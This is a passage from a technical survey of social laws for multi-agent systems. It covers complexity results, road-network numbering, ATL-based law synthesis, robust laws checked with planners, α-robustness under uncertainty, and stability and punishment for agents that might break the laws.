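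This method needs a short list of strategies. If a strategy is a complete plan, an agent with 20 states and five actions in each has 5^20 strategies (about 10^14), which makes the method too slow even for a single goal.

Moses and Tennenholtz derive a practical suggestion from the result. Agents often build complicated plans from a few basic tasks, such as going to a neighbouring place or putting down an object. For each task, the designer can write a *social routine* that is sure to succeed as long as all other agents also use only these routines. A routine for filling a glass of water, for example, might require an agent to queue at the sink. Agents can then combine the routines as they like without checking whether each new plan is lawful.

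### Is it good news that the problem is in NP?

Moses and Tennenholtz see a positive side to NP-completeness, which is usually considered bad news. A computer can efficiently check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, so a designer can work off-line by trial and error, proposing a law together with the agents' plans, checking them, and revising the law if the check fails.

The checking method works backwards from the goal. Suppose the blue robot on the four-square grid follows the clockwise law and wants to reach the south-east square. The computer first marks every configuration in which the blue robot is there. It then marks those in which the blue robot is in the north-east square, because its next move takes it to the goal and the red robot can't lawfully enter the same square. In the next round, the computer marks those in which the blue robot is in the north-west square. These include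 the starting configuration, so the plan passes the check.

This argument's weakness is that the theorem assumes a fixed number of agents. The method goes through configurations, and with 100 states per agent there are 10,000 for two agents, 10^10 for five and 10^100 for fifty. Moses and Tennenholtz's own warehouse example has fifty robots, which is far too many for the method. A designer can sometimes avoid listing configurations by using the structure of the system. For example, the safety argument for the minimal ring law considers only one station and its neighbours, so it works for any number of robots.

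The designer also has to supply plans with the law. Otherwise the computer has to search for them, which can be hard too. A failed check shows only that one proposal doesn't work. The useful social law problem also requires the designer to report when no useful law exists, but after a thousand failed proposals the designer may still not know whether to keep trying. Moses and Tennenholtz's reading is therefore convincing for small systems where the designer already has a good idea for a law, but much less so for large fleets.

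### A law for any road network without dead ends

When robots only travel on roads, a designer can often construct a useful law without trial and error. *Determination of social laws for multi-agent mobilization* (Onn and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives a method that does this for any *two-connected* network, meaning one with at least three junctions that stays in one piece if any single junction closes. Such a network has no dead ends. The method takes time proportional to the number of roads.

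The robots can't see one another, but they share a clock. They enter the network at the same junction, one time unit apart. The law fixes the direction and speed of travel on every road it leaves open.

To set the directions and speeds, the method gives each junction a number, starting with 0 at the entrance. Roads lead from lower to higher numbers, except those between the highest number and the entrance, which lead back to 0. Roads between equal numbers stay closed. A robot must take exactly 4 − 1 = 3 time units to travel a road from junction 1 to junction 4, however long the road is. A robot therefore reaches junction 4 four time units after leaving the entrance, whichever route it takes.

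This prevents collisions. Robots that entered at different times reach each junction at different times, and none can catch up with another between junctions because all robots on a road drive at the same speed. If there are more robots than numbers, the law slows traffic on the road back to the entrance so that no robot finishes a lap while others are still entering. The grid law that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved both minimal and simple uses the same principle, with every robot advancing by one number at each step.

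The method numbers the junctions as follows:

1. Give the entrance the number 0 and one of its neighbours the number 1.
2. Find a path that starts and ends at two different numbered junctions and passes only through unnumbered ones.
3. Number the new junctions upwards from the end with the lower number. If there aren't enough numbers before the other end, raise the number at that end, and any others at least as high, to make room.
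4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every junction has a number.

Each new junction then has a road in from a lower-numbered junction and a road out to a higher-numbered one. A robot can always continue to the highest-numbered junction, return to the entrance and set out for any other junction.

Onn and Tennenholtz demonstrate this on a cube whose corners are junctions and whose edges are roads of length one. Going around the bottom, the corners are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 1, and the corners above them are numbered 5, 4, 3 and 4. A lap takes six time units, and up to six robots can use the network. From either corner numbered 1, a robot may drive straight up to a 4 or get there through 2 and 3. The direct road is a third as long, but the robot has to drive at a third of the speed, so it saves no time.

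These slow roads limit the method more when robots take up space. The six robots on the cube are points. If robots must stay at least one unit apart, Onn and Tennenholtz's limit is the number of different junction numbers times the lowest speed, which for the cube is 6 × 1/3 = 2 robots. The basic method also assumes that robots can change speed instantly, although entering further apart can give them time to accelerate and brake.

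If a road closes, the designer can quickly compute a new law, as long as the remaining network is two-connected. But all the robots then have to switch to the new law together.

This result doesn't contradict NP-completeness, because the general problem also includes agents whose actions have far more complicated effects than driving along a road. Even on roads, finding the best law can be hard. The numbering for the cube is as short as possible, but Onn and Sperber (2003), in *Social network coordination and graph routing*, show that it is generally hard to find the best numbering, or even one close to it. They also identify some networks without crossing roads for which a computer can find a short numbering efficiently, but they leave open how hard the problem is for such networks in general.

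### Goals in temporal logic

A designer may want a law to guarantee more than agents' ability to travel between places. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) to describe what groups of agents can achieve in systems where several agents act at once. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F *p* means that the agents in group A have a strategy that eventually makes *p* true, whatever everyone else does. With G in place of F, the formula means that they can keep *p* true forever, and with X it means that they can make *p* true at the next step.

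The group can also be empty. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G *p* means that *p* stays true whatever anybody does, so it can express a safety goal. For the two robots on four squares, the designer's requirements are:

- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (the robots have not collided)
- ⟨⟨blue⟩⟩F (the blue robot is in the south-east square)
- ⟨⟨red⟩⟩F (the red robot is in the north-west square)

At the start, all three are false without a law and true under the clockwise law. The last two resemble liveness goals, but F sets no deadline.

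Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge used ATL for social laws in 2007. As Galimullin and colleagues describe this approach, a law consists of an objective, written as a formula, and a list of the actions each agent may not take in each state. Applying the law removes every transition that involves a prohibited action. The law is *effective* if the objective then holds in every state the agents can still reach. If the objective is that an agent can attain some goal, effectiveness resembles Moses and Tennenholtz's requirement that the agent always be able to attain it.

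A *model checker*, a program that finds the states in which a formula is true, can test whether a law is effective. For ATL, this takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. The designer doesn't have to supply any plans, because the model checker computes what the agents can achieve.

*Feasibility* is the problem of deciding whether an effective law exists, and *synthesis* is the problem of finding one. A designer can also turn these into model-checking problems by adding an extra agent that chooses a law in the first step. An effective law exists if the objective always holds after one of this agent's choices, and that choice is the law. But the model then needs a copy of the system for every possible law, so it grows exponentially. Writing the problem in ATL lets designers use existing model checkers, but it doesn't make the search easy.

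In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) also use ATL for the conditions within a law. Shoham and Tennenholtz's conditions describe the current state, such as "another robot is in the corridor". An ATL condition can also describe what agents are able to do. For example, a law could allow a robot to enter a corridor only if the robot can guarantee getting out at the other end.

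Designers can also combine such laws by basing one on the assumption that robots already follow another. If every robot keeps to the right, for example, the corridor rule may allow robots to enter corridors that would otherwise be too risky.

Galimullin and Kuijer prove that finding these more expressive laws is still NP-complete. The hard part of the proof is showing that the laws' conditions never need to be too long for a computer to read in polynomial time. This holds because whenever a formula can distinguish two states, a formula of polynomial length can too, if repeated parts count only once. Galimullin and Kuijer expect the problem to become much harder with more expressive languages for agents that remember earlier states.

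### Adding abilities, limited sight and the cost of bans

A designer can sometimes achieve an objective by giving agents new actions instead of taking actions away. In the oxygen tank example from Galimullin and colleagues (2026), one robot can initially move only left. The two robots must move in the same direction, so they need two steps to reach the patient and have to cross a warm balcony. If the designer also lets that robot move right, they can reach the patient in one step.

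Galimullin and colleagues prove that deciding whether a limited set of such changes is enough is NP-complete. This holds whether the designer may only add actions, only remove them, or do both. Adding actions is therefore no easier in the worst case than designing prohibitions.

An agent that can't see the whole system must choose the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. This restriction makes it hard even to check whether an objective holds. A computer could do so in polynomial time if it could get immediate answers to NP problems along the way, but no polynomial-time method is known without such help.

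In Moses and Tennenholtz's model, each agent also sees only its own state, so checking a law involves searching for the agents' plans unless the designer supplies them.

*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* considers social laws in which each ban has a cost. The designer assigns a value to each of several ATL objectives and looks for the law with the largest total value minus costs. Suppose preventing collisions is worth 100 and each ban costs 8. A law that prevents collisions is worth 60 if it uses five bans and 20 if it uses ten. Finding the best law is as hard as any problem that a computer could solve in polynomial time with the help of an NP solver.

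The paper therefore translates the problem into an *integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. Some variables indicate whether the law bans a given action in a given state, and others indicate which parts of the objectives are true in that state. Further constraints ensure that every agent has at least one allowed action in every state. A designer can then use solvers that industry already applies to large problems.

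The translation doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty, and the program can become very large. It needs variables for each joint action in each state, and ten agents with five actions each have 5^10, or almost ten million, joint actions.

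## Laws that let each agent plan as if it were alone

Under a useful law, an agent has at least one plan that is sure to work, but it may have to search for that plan among others that can fail. Suppose a robot can reach its office through a private corridor or through a shared one that the law allows other robots to block. The law is useful because the private corridor always works. But a robot that plans as if the building were empty may choose the shared corridor and get stuck.

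Karpas and colleagues call a law *robust* if any plan that would work for an agent alone also works when the others are active. Under such a law, no agent has to think about the others when it plans.

### Solo plans and waiting

Karpas and colleagues describe a system in a version of STRIPS, a standard language for automated planning, using facts that can be true or false, such as "the hammer is in the toolbox". Each agent has its own actions and a goal, which is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

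A *solo plan* is a fixed sequence of lawful actions that reaches an agent's goal if no other agent acts. Unlike a lawful plan in the earlier models, it doesn't specify an action for every state, so the agent can't change course when something unexpected happens. The agents act one at a time, and a scheduler decides whose turn it is. Karpas and colleagues assume that the scheduler may choose the worst possible order.

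In the main example, technicians share tools to repair machines. If one technician leaves the hammer beside a machine, another who expects it in the toolbox will fail. The law therefore lets technicians put tools down only at the toolbox and adds "hands empty" to each technician's goal. In this model, a law can change goals and preconditions as well as remove actions.

A technician can still fail by reaching for the hammer while somebody else is using it. The law can prevent this by marking a precondition as *wait for*, which means the agent delays the action until the condition is true. This makes sense only if the agent can sense the condition and another agent can bring it about.

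Agents that wait for a resource instead of failing when it is unavailable can deadlock. One technician may hold the hammer and wait for the wrench while another holds the wrench and waits for the hammer. To prevent this, Karpas and colleagues add a rule that nobody may hold more than one tool.

*Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example on a grid with two columns and three rows. A red robot starts in the north-east and must reach the middle square of the west column. A blue robot starts in the south-west and must reach the middle square of the east column. If both go through the middle row, they may collide. If the law makes them wait for a free square, they may face each other in the middle row forever. If the law also allows only anticlockwise moves, red travels through the north-west and blue through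 the south-east, and their paths share no square.

This law is robust partly because planning "alone" here means planning as if the other robot stays parked on its starting square. If red's plan left blue out entirely, red could add a full lap before stopping at its goal, and on that lap it might have to wait forever behind blue, which had already stopped at its own goal.

### Rational and adversarial robustness

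A law is *rationally robust* if all agents reach their goals whichever solo plans they choose and in whatever order they act, as long as they wait when the law requires it. It is *adversarially robust* if each agent's solo plans also work when the others give up their own goals and take any lawful actions that might obstruct that agent.

The technicians' law is only rationally robust. A technician could lawfully take the hammer and never give it up, so anyone else who needed it would wait forever. Rational robustness excludes this case because every solo plan must end with the technician holding nothing. The law isn't useful in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's sense either, since no plan guarantees a repair that needs the hammer.

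A method for checking rational robustness can also check adversarial robustness. To test whether agent 1 is safe, the designer merges all the other agents into one and gives the merged agent a goal that is always true, so any sequence of lawful actions counts as a solo plan for it. The designer repeats this test for each agent.

### Asking a planner to find a failure

Karpas and colleagues turn the check of a social law into an ordinary planning problem, where each solution is a way the law can fail. With *n* agents, the problem contains *n* + 1 copies of every fact. Each agent has its own copy, which records what would be true if it had acted alone. The last copy records what is true when all the agents act.

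The planner then looks for a sequence in which every agent reaches its goal in its private copy, but in the shared copy an action fails, an agent waits forever, or one agent undoes another's goal. If the planner finds such a sequence, it is a counterexample that shows the designer which plans clash and in what order. If the planner proves that none exists, the law is rationally robust, provided each agent has at least one solo plan.

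The translation is short. With three agents and 50 facts, it needs 200 copies of facts and some bookkeeping. But the planning problem can still be hard.

Karpas and colleagues tested an ordinary planner, FF, and three planners designed to prove that a problem has no solution. Each had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems FF and the best of the three specialised planners solved.

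| Domain | Problems | No law: FF | No law: best specialised planner | With law: FF | With law: best specialised planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and tools | 11 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Robot arms stacking blocks | 20 | 20 | 1 | no law found | no law found |
| Drivers and trucks | 20 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Aircraft and passengers | 20 | 20 | 3 | 17 | 20 |

FF usually found a counterexample within seconds when there was no law. When a law was robust, the planner had to prove that no counterexample existed, and the specialised planners were generally better at this. In one of the larger repair problems, the proof took FF 679 seconds and the fastest specialised planner less than three. A designer doesn't know in advance whether a law is robust, so it makes sense to run both types of planner.

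The counterexamples also helped Karpas and colleagues write the laws. The law for aircraft needed only one rule, which assigns each passenger to an aircraft, but the law for trucks took ten attempts. When drivers had to wait for a truck to be empty before boarding, the truck sometimes became empty somewhere else. When they also had to wait for it to be in the right place, some waited forever because nobody brought it back. The final law for trucks has six rules, one of which lets each driver board only one truck.

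Tuisov and colleagues nevertheless call a robust law for drivers and trucks unworkable, because drivers without a truck of their own depend on others to return one. Between them, the planners verified the six rules on 17 specific problems, so the rules may not suit other assignments of trucks and goals.

For the robot arms, Karpas and colleagues found no reasonable law. Suppose one arm has to put block A on block B, and another has to put B on C. Each arm can do its task alone. But if the first arm finishes early, the second can't move B without undoing the first arm's work. The arms have to cooperate, and a law that only keeps agents out of each other's way doesn't make them do so.

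### Building a law from its counterexamples

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) automates this trial and error for laws that only ban actions. The program first checks the empty law, which bans nothing. If the planner returns a counterexample, the program tries banning each action in it and checks the resulting laws in the same way.

Every robust law must ban at least one action in the counterexample, because otherwise the agents could still carry out the whole sequence. The program therefore only needs to consider bans on those actions at that point. In a system with 800 actions and a counterexample of 30, this leaves at most 30 bans to try instead of 800.

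The program also drops a law as soon as some agent has no solo plan, since adding more bans can't restore one. Neither shortcut discards a robust law that the program could otherwise have reached, so given enough time, the search finds a robust law or proves that none exists. However, finding useful laws is NP-complete even in simpler models.

Nir and colleagues tried eight versions of the search on 91 problems from five domains. Together, the versions solved 22 problems, finding laws for 18 and proving that the other four have no robust law of this kind. The best single version solved 18 problems. It gave priority to banning actions that had appeared often in earlier counterexamples, especially before the failure.

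For the 22 solved problems, the searches generated 51,965 candidate laws. Under 18,406 of these, some agent could no longer reach its goal. The planners found counterexamples to 33,476 of the rest and could not decide one. The program therefore spent most of its work rejecting bad laws, and the number of candidate laws grew too quickly for it to solve most of the 91 problems.

Some of the laws were much stricter than necessary. In one aircraft problem, a search that tried short laws first found one with four bans, while a search that kept adding bans to the same law ended with 48 or 49. A designer could shorten such a law by dropping bans one at a time and repeating the check each time. This always leads to a law from which no set of bans can be dropped, because removing a ban never takes away a solo plan and adding one never creates a new clash. So if a group of bans can be dropped together,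 each ban in it can also be dropped on its own. The same method can fail for useful laws, as the example of the two robots with radios showed.

Each ban covers one specific action, such as aircraft 1 boarding passenger 3 in a particular city. The resulting law may not help when the passengers change, unlike a general rule that assigns every passenger to an aircraft. The program also can't add "wait for" conditions, which were essential to the technicians' law.

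### Actions that take time and agents that replan

In the original model, only one agent acts at a time. Nir and Karpas argue in *Automated Verification of Social Laws for Continuous Time Multi-Robot Systems* (2019) that real robots would need a central controller to take turns like this, which defeats the purpose of a social law. Their model lets actions overlap and gives actions conditions that must stay true while the action runs, such as "no car is crossing from the side".

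They tested the method on two real robots that clean squares of a grid. In less than three seconds, the planner found that one robot might try to enter an occupied square. After they added a "wait for" condition, the planner found a deadlock in less than a second. They then gave each robot its own territory, but the planner couldn't prove within 30 minutes that this law was robust. The only law it proved robust was one for four cars at a junction, which took less than a second.

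In another of their examples, two thirsty agents share a cup, and the law requires each to return it to the table. The law has to work for every solo plan, and the planner found one in which the first agent fills the cup, drinks, fills it again and puts it back full, so the second agent can't fill it. Refilling the cup is pointless, but the first agent still reaches its goal, so the law also has to require agents to return the cup empty.

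*Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings*, by Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, extends the check to numerical quantities. Tuisov and colleagues give a more general translation that covers both numerical and ordinary problems. With the same planner, their translation verified laws for 16 ordinary problems, compared with 14 for the original, but was slightly slower.

Agents may also change their plans while running. They can then get into a *livelock*, in which they keep acting without making progress, as when two people in a corridor repeatedly step aside in the same direction. *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) extends the check to find livelocks without keeping track of each agent's current plan.

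### Chance and rewards

In all these models, an action always has the same effect, and an agent either reaches its goal or doesn't. Fernandez and colleagues add chance and rewards, and ask how much an agent can lose by planning alone.

An agent's *single-agent projection* is the system with every other agent following a fixed default policy, usually doing nothing. It is a Markov decision process, a model in which one agent's choices determine how likely each next situation is and how much reward the agent gets. Let E_i be the average total reward that agent *i* earns in its projection if it plans optimally.

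A system is *α-robust* if every agent earns at least α × E_i when all the agents follow plans that are optimal in their own projections. If α = 1, each agent earns at least as much as it would alone, but if α = 0.5, it may earn only half as much. Fernandez and colleagues call E_i the "guaranteed utility", but note that it isn't strictly guaranteed and serves as a benchmark.

They compute the highest possible α in two stages. In the first, they solve each agent's projection. The value of a situation *s* for agent *i* is

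V_i(s) = max over *a* of [ R_i(s, a) + γ · Σ P_i(s, a, s′) · V_i(s′) ]

Here R_i is the immediate reward for action *a*, P_i is the probability that *s′* comes next, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. The sum runs over all possible next situations. E_i is the average of V_i over the possible starting situations. The computer also lists every action that achieves the maximum in each situation, because the designer can't know which of several equally good actions an agent will choose.

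In the second stage, the computer looks for the worst outcome these choices allow. For each agent *i*, it solves a new problem in which a single imaginary opponent chooses for all the agents, including agent *i*, and tries to make agent *i*'s reward as small as possible. The opponent may use only the actions listed in the first stage. Let F_i be the average total reward agent *i* still earns. Then

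α* = min over *i* of F_i / E_i

No α higher than α* is possible, because the agents might follow the optimal solo plans that the opponent chose. The value α* is safe, because no other combination of optimal solo plans is worse than the one the opponent chose.

Suppose robot 1 would earn 10 alone and at worst earns 8, while robot 2 would earn 20 alone and at worst earns 10. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, so α* = 0.5. For robot 1, an α* of 0.5 implies a guarantee of only 5, although the robot always earns at least 8. A designer who wants to know each robot's guarantee therefore needs the separate ratios.

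The calculation assumes that agents act optimally even in situations they would never reach alone. This matters because another agent may push them into one. Planning in a projection is much easier than planning in the full game, since an agent considers only its own actions. But the designer still has to check the situations of the whole system, whose number grows quickly with the number of agents, and the experiments use only two agents.

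### Swapping corners when robots may stand still

The example of two robots swapping corners on four squares shows that the result depends heavily on the default policy and the agents' goals. Under the clockwise law, each robot has only one lawful action in each square, so its default must also be to move clockwise. Each robot's projection therefore matches what actually happens. Both robots earn their one point, and α* = 1.

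Suppose the law also lets robots stand still. The red robot can then stay in the south-east square and cause the same collision as when its motor stalls. Waiting doesn't help the blue robot, because the law lets the red robot stay there forever. No plan guarantees that the blue robot will arrive, so the law is no longer useful.

The effect on α is less obvious. If standing still is the default, the red robot is parked on the blue robot's goal in the blue robot's projection. The most the blue robot can earn alone is zero, so promising it any share of that amount guarantees it nothing. In their experiments, Fernandez and colleagues avoid this problem by starting both robots outside the grid and giving them an action to enter, so each robot plans for an empty grid.

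If delays reduce a robot's reward, an optimal solo plan never includes standing still, and α* is 1 again. If delays don't affect the reward, "wait for two steps, then go" is as good as going immediately. One robot may then wait while the other goes, so they can collide, and α* falls to 0. The law and the grid are the same in both cases, so the change in α* comes only from the rewards.

### What the other agents may do

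α-robustness thus protects an agent from other agents that plan optimally for themselves, but not from everything the law permits. The table compares it with the other guarantees.

| Guarantee | Which of an agent's own plans must work | What the other agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Useful law (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz) | at least one lawful plan | follow any lawful plans |
| Adversarial robustness | every solo plan | take any lawful actions |
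| Rational robustness | every solo plan | follow any solo plans |
| α-robustness | every optimal solo plan, which must earn at least α × E_i | follow any optimal solo plans |

Robots can easily depart from optimal solo plans. A robot with a fast but imperfect planner may take a slightly longer route that the check did not cover. A more sophisticated robot can also cause problems if it predicts the others' movements and adjusts its route to them, because it then no longer follows a plan that is optimal for a robot alone.

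Fernandez and colleagues suggest allowing for imperfect planners by including almost optimal actions. This would cover more behaviour, but the guaranteed share would stay the same or fall.

The designer also has to know every agent's rewards. A new errand changes a robot's optimal solo plans and may change α, so the designer has to check the law again. This isn't necessary under a rule such as keeping to the right. Karpas and colleagues face a similar problem with goals, and note that their method could cover a list of possible goals for each agent.

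In return, each agent's planning becomes much simpler, and the designer can compare laws that leave some risk. This approach suits a fleet whose owner supplies all the planners and knows the tasks.

### When going slowly helps

Fernandez and colleagues tested their method on grids with two rows and *n* columns. The penalty is 1 for each step and 100 for a collision. A move succeeds with probability 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and otherwise takes the robot to another neighbouring square.

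These rewards are negative, but the definition of α-robustness assumes positive ones, so the formula would have to change for costs. If a trip costs 5 alone and 100 in the worst case, F/E is (−100)/(−5) = 20, so a worse result gives a higher score. The reverse ratio, 5/100 = 0.05, falls as the result gets worse, as α should. Fernandez and colleagues mention that a similar definition is possible for costs but don't write it out. They plot values of α between 0 and 1, which would fit the reverse ratio.

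When moves always succeed, robots that travel in separate lanes have α = 1 without any law, whether they go in the same or opposite directions, because each robot's only optimal solo plan is to stay in its lane. Robots that swap corners have to change rows somewhere, and every column is equally good for a robot alone. Some combinations of these plans lead to a collision, so α is low. A law that makes the robots travel clockwise and change rows only at the far end raises α to 1. When moves can go wrong, α is below 1 in all of these cases.

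In another set of experiments, robots could choose their speed. A fast move cost 1 but could go wrong, while a slow move cost 2 and always succeeded. Fernandez and colleagues tested a law that required robots to go slowly. They judged it by comparing the guaranteed upper limit on each robot's cost, which depends on both α and the cost of travelling alone.

| Situation | Fast moves always succeed | Fast moves succeed with probability 0.6 or 0.8 |
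|---|---|---|
| Separate lanes, same direction | going slowly only adds cost | no difference |
| Separate lanes, opposite directions | only adds cost | helps |
| Swapping corners, clockwise law | only adds cost | helps on short grids, hurts on long ones |
| Swapping corners, no clockwise law | only adds cost | only adds cost |

Going slowly helps most clearly when the robots pass each other in opposite directions, where a slip into the other lane can cause a collision. On long grids with the clockwise law, the penalty for every slow move outweighs the benefit. Without the clockwise law, going slowly doesn't help robots that swap corners, because their plans conflict and they can collide even if every move succeeds.

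Fernandez and colleagues suggest a more selective law that slows robots down only when another is nearby. They also want to generate laws automatically, as Nir and colleagues do, but expect chance to make the search harder. A counterexample would then be a set of plans covering many possible sequences of actions, rather than a single sequence, so the search would have to include bans on even those actions that the agents would rarely take.

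## What happens when agents do not obey

A useful law can give an agent a reason to break it. Under the ban on driving fast, each of the two delivery robots delivers three parcels an hour. If one drives fast while the other obeys, the fast robot delivers five and the obedient one delivers one. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein made this a general objection to social laws, writing that if everyone else obeys, "an agent might do better by breaking them". They wanted rules to be *stable*, so that no company gains by building an agent that departs from them. They considered stability especially important in open systems, where new agents keep arriving with new goals and strategies.

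Researchers have looked for laws that no agent gains from breaking, for ways to punish or pay agents, and for laws that still work when some agents disobey.

### Laws that a cautious agent has no reason to break

Tennenholtz studies two agents that meet once and judge each strategy by its worst possible payoff. A useful law is *quasi-stable* if no prohibited strategy guarantees an agent more than its best permitted one, as long as the other agent obeys. The law is *stable* if, also, all of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee it the same payoff. Tennenholtz adds this condition because an agent has no reason to use a permitted strategy that guarantees less than another.

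The ban on driving fast isn't stable, since a robot that breaks it gets five parcels instead of three. A law that requires one robot to drive fast and the other to drive slowly is stable, because either robot would lose parcels by breaking it. The slow robot would drop from one parcel to none, and the fast robot from five to three. But no stable law guarantees each robot three parcels.

A convention can guarantee the agents as much as any looser law, but it also reveals exactly what each agent will do. Suppose two robots with different owners each store a parcel overnight on shelf A or shelf B. Instead of storing its parcel, a robot can raid one shelf and take whatever it finds. The table shows what a robot gets when the other stores its parcel. A robot gets nothing if its parcel is stolen or if both robots raid.

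| | Other robot uses shelf A | Other robot uses shelf B | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store on either shelf | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raid shelf A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Raid shelf B | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The designer wants to guarantee each robot one point. A convention has to assign each robot a shelf, so each robot knows where the other's parcel is and can get two points by raiding that shelf. This makes every convention unstable. A law that bans raids but lets the robots choose their shelves is stable, because a raider might pick the empty shelf and get nothing.

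Tennenholtz uses a similarly structured game, about two investors, to prove that some games have a stable law but no stable convention. The permitted strategies all give the same payoff, but each one defeats a different violation. A designer therefore has to leave agents enough freedom that would-be violators can't predict which permitted strategy they will face. This adds another consideration to the golden mean problem.

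This protection is weak against a robot that acts on probabilities. If the other robot uses shelf A on 60 percent of nights, raiding shelf A brings 1.2 points on average, more than obeying does. Tennenholtz's theory assumes that agents don't have such statistics. The law is also stable for agents that minimise *regret* instead of looking at the worst payoff. Regret is the difference between what an agent got and the most it could have got if it had known the other's choice. A robot that stores its parcel can have a regret of at most one point, while a raider can have a regret of two.

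### Games without a stable law

Suppose a security robot wants to be in the same corridor as a cleaning robot, and the cleaning robot wants to be alone. There are two corridors, and neither robot values any two outcomes equally. Under any convention, one of the robots would rather switch corridors. If a law lets a robot use both corridors, one corridor guarantees that robot a higher payoff than the other, so the law fails the second condition. Tennenholtz uses a game of this kind to prove that some games have no stable law, however low a payoff the designer wants to guarantee. The empty law is still quasi-stable here because it prohibits nothing, so neither robot can break it.

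In another type of game, two agents draw if they make the same choice. If they choose differently, they either draw or one wins at the other's expense. If some choice never loses, the designer can require both agents to make it. Otherwise, the designer can try to split the choices into two groups so that no choice beats another in its own group. Banning one group then gives a stable law, because every banned choice loses to some permitted one. Rock-paper-scissors allows neither solution, and no stable law guarantees both players a draw.

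Finding a stable law is NP-complete, even if the designer has a complete table of payoffs, whereas finding a stable convention is easy because a computer can test every pair of strategies. Tennenholtz's proof again starts from a 3-SAT formula. For each clause, each agent has seven strategies, one for each way to make the clause true, and an extra strategy for exploiting the other agent. The extra strategy loses if the other agent picks one of that clause's seven strategies, and wins if the other agent picks one of another clause's seven. A stable law must permit exactly one of each clause's seven strategies, because if it permitted none, the extra strategy would be sure to win, and if it permitted two, the agents could contradict each other. The permitted strategies must also agree with one another, so together they satisfy the formula.

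The search is manageable if one agent has far fewer strategies than the other. If the first agent has 1,024 strategies and the second has ten, a computer can go through all 1,023 ways to leave the second at least one strategy, and quickly work out the matching restrictions on the first.

### Punishment by reliable agents

When a law isn't stable by itself, a designer who controls some of the agents can use them to enforce it. In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a warehouse where robots must return every tool to its place. The law works well until a new company, under pressure to perform better, programs its robot to save time by not returning tools. They suggest that the designer build some robots to punish those that break the law, and announce this in advance. If the threat is strong enough, no rational company will break the law, and the robots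 never have to carry out the punishment.

In their model, agents meet at random in pairs, again and again. Each can cooperate, as the law requires, or exploit the other:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent exploits |
|---|---|---|
| This agent cooperates | 2 | −10 |
| This agent exploits | 10 | −5 |

An agent that breaks the law gets 10 when it meets an obedient agent, which is 8 more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A punisher that knows about the violation exploits the violator in return, so the violator gets −5, which is 7 less than it would get by cooperating. The threat of punishment deters violations only if the ratio of punishers to merely obedient agents is greater than 8 to 7. If a violator is equally likely to meet any of 15 other agents, eight of them punishers and seven merely obedient, it averages exactly 2, the same as it would get by cooperating. With nine punishers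 and six obedient agents, it averages only 1.

For games like this one, where both agents have the same choices and payoffs, the general condition is

(1 − q) · b − q · v < e

Here *q* is the proportion of the other agents that punish, *b* is the most a violator can get from an obedient agent, *v* is the loss a punisher can impose, and *e* is the payoff for obeying. In the example, the condition is 10(1 − q) − 5q < 2, so *q* must exceed 8/15. To find the most effective punishment, the punisher treats the violator's loss as its own gain and chooses its best strategy for the resulting game, ignoring its own payoffs in the original game.

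The number of punishers needed also depends on the law they enforce. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 0 instead of 2. The designer could still require both agents to cooperate, or could let one exploit the other in each meeting and assign the roles at random. An agent that always obeys averages 0 under both laws. If both must cooperate, a violator gets 10 from every obedient agent, so more than two thirds of the others have to be punishers. With assigned roles, an agent gains from disobeying only when it is assigned to be exploited, and the gain is only a reduction in its loss from 10 to 5. Slightly more than one third of the others are then enough to deter violations, but each meeting is much less fair.

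More than half of the agents is a large share to devote to punishment in a warehouse full of other companies' robots. A harsher punishment would reduce the number of punishers needed, but in a system with safety goals the designer can't let them ram other robots. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that punishers can observe violations or learn about them, that violators know about the threat and weigh it correctly, and that the designer's agents never crash.

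An agent that learns by trial and error may not know about a threat until it has been punished. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider how an agent under the designer's control could teach such a learner to cooperate. In the game above, any successful teacher has to vary its behaviour, because the learner gets more by exploiting whether the teacher always cooperates or always exploits.

### Compliance as a game

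Even if a law makes everybody better off, an agent may prefer to break it while the others obey. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) describes this as a game in which each agent decides, before the system starts, whether to comply with a proposed law.

In their example, two agents want the same resource, and only one can have it at a time. Each agent ranks its goals, and a situation is worth the highest-ranked goal that it guarantees the agent. Without a law, both agents are at level 4, where it always remains possible that they will get the resource, but nothing ensures it. The proposed law requires whichever agent has the resource to hand it over at the next step. If both comply, each is sure to get the resource again and again, which is level 6. If only one complies, the other can keep the resource as long as it likes and reaches level 7, while the obedient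 agent stays at level 4. The table shows how many levels each gains compared with having no law:

| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 complies | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 disobeys | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The law is *individually rational*, meaning that every agent is better off if all comply than if there is no law. But it isn't a *Nash implementation*, a law under which no agent gains by disobeying while the others comply. Here each agent would gain three levels by disobeying alone, instead of two by complying.

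A law can be a Nash implementation without being fair. Suppose the law requires only agent 1 to hand over the resource. Agent 1 gains nothing by disobeying, because agent 2 can keep the resource anyway, so the law is a Nash implementation. So is a law that forbids agent 1 ever to give up the resource. Agent 1 is willing to obey, and the law doesn't restrict agent 2, which may never get the resource. A designer therefore has to check whether each agent can reach its goals, as well as whether it has an incentive to disobey.

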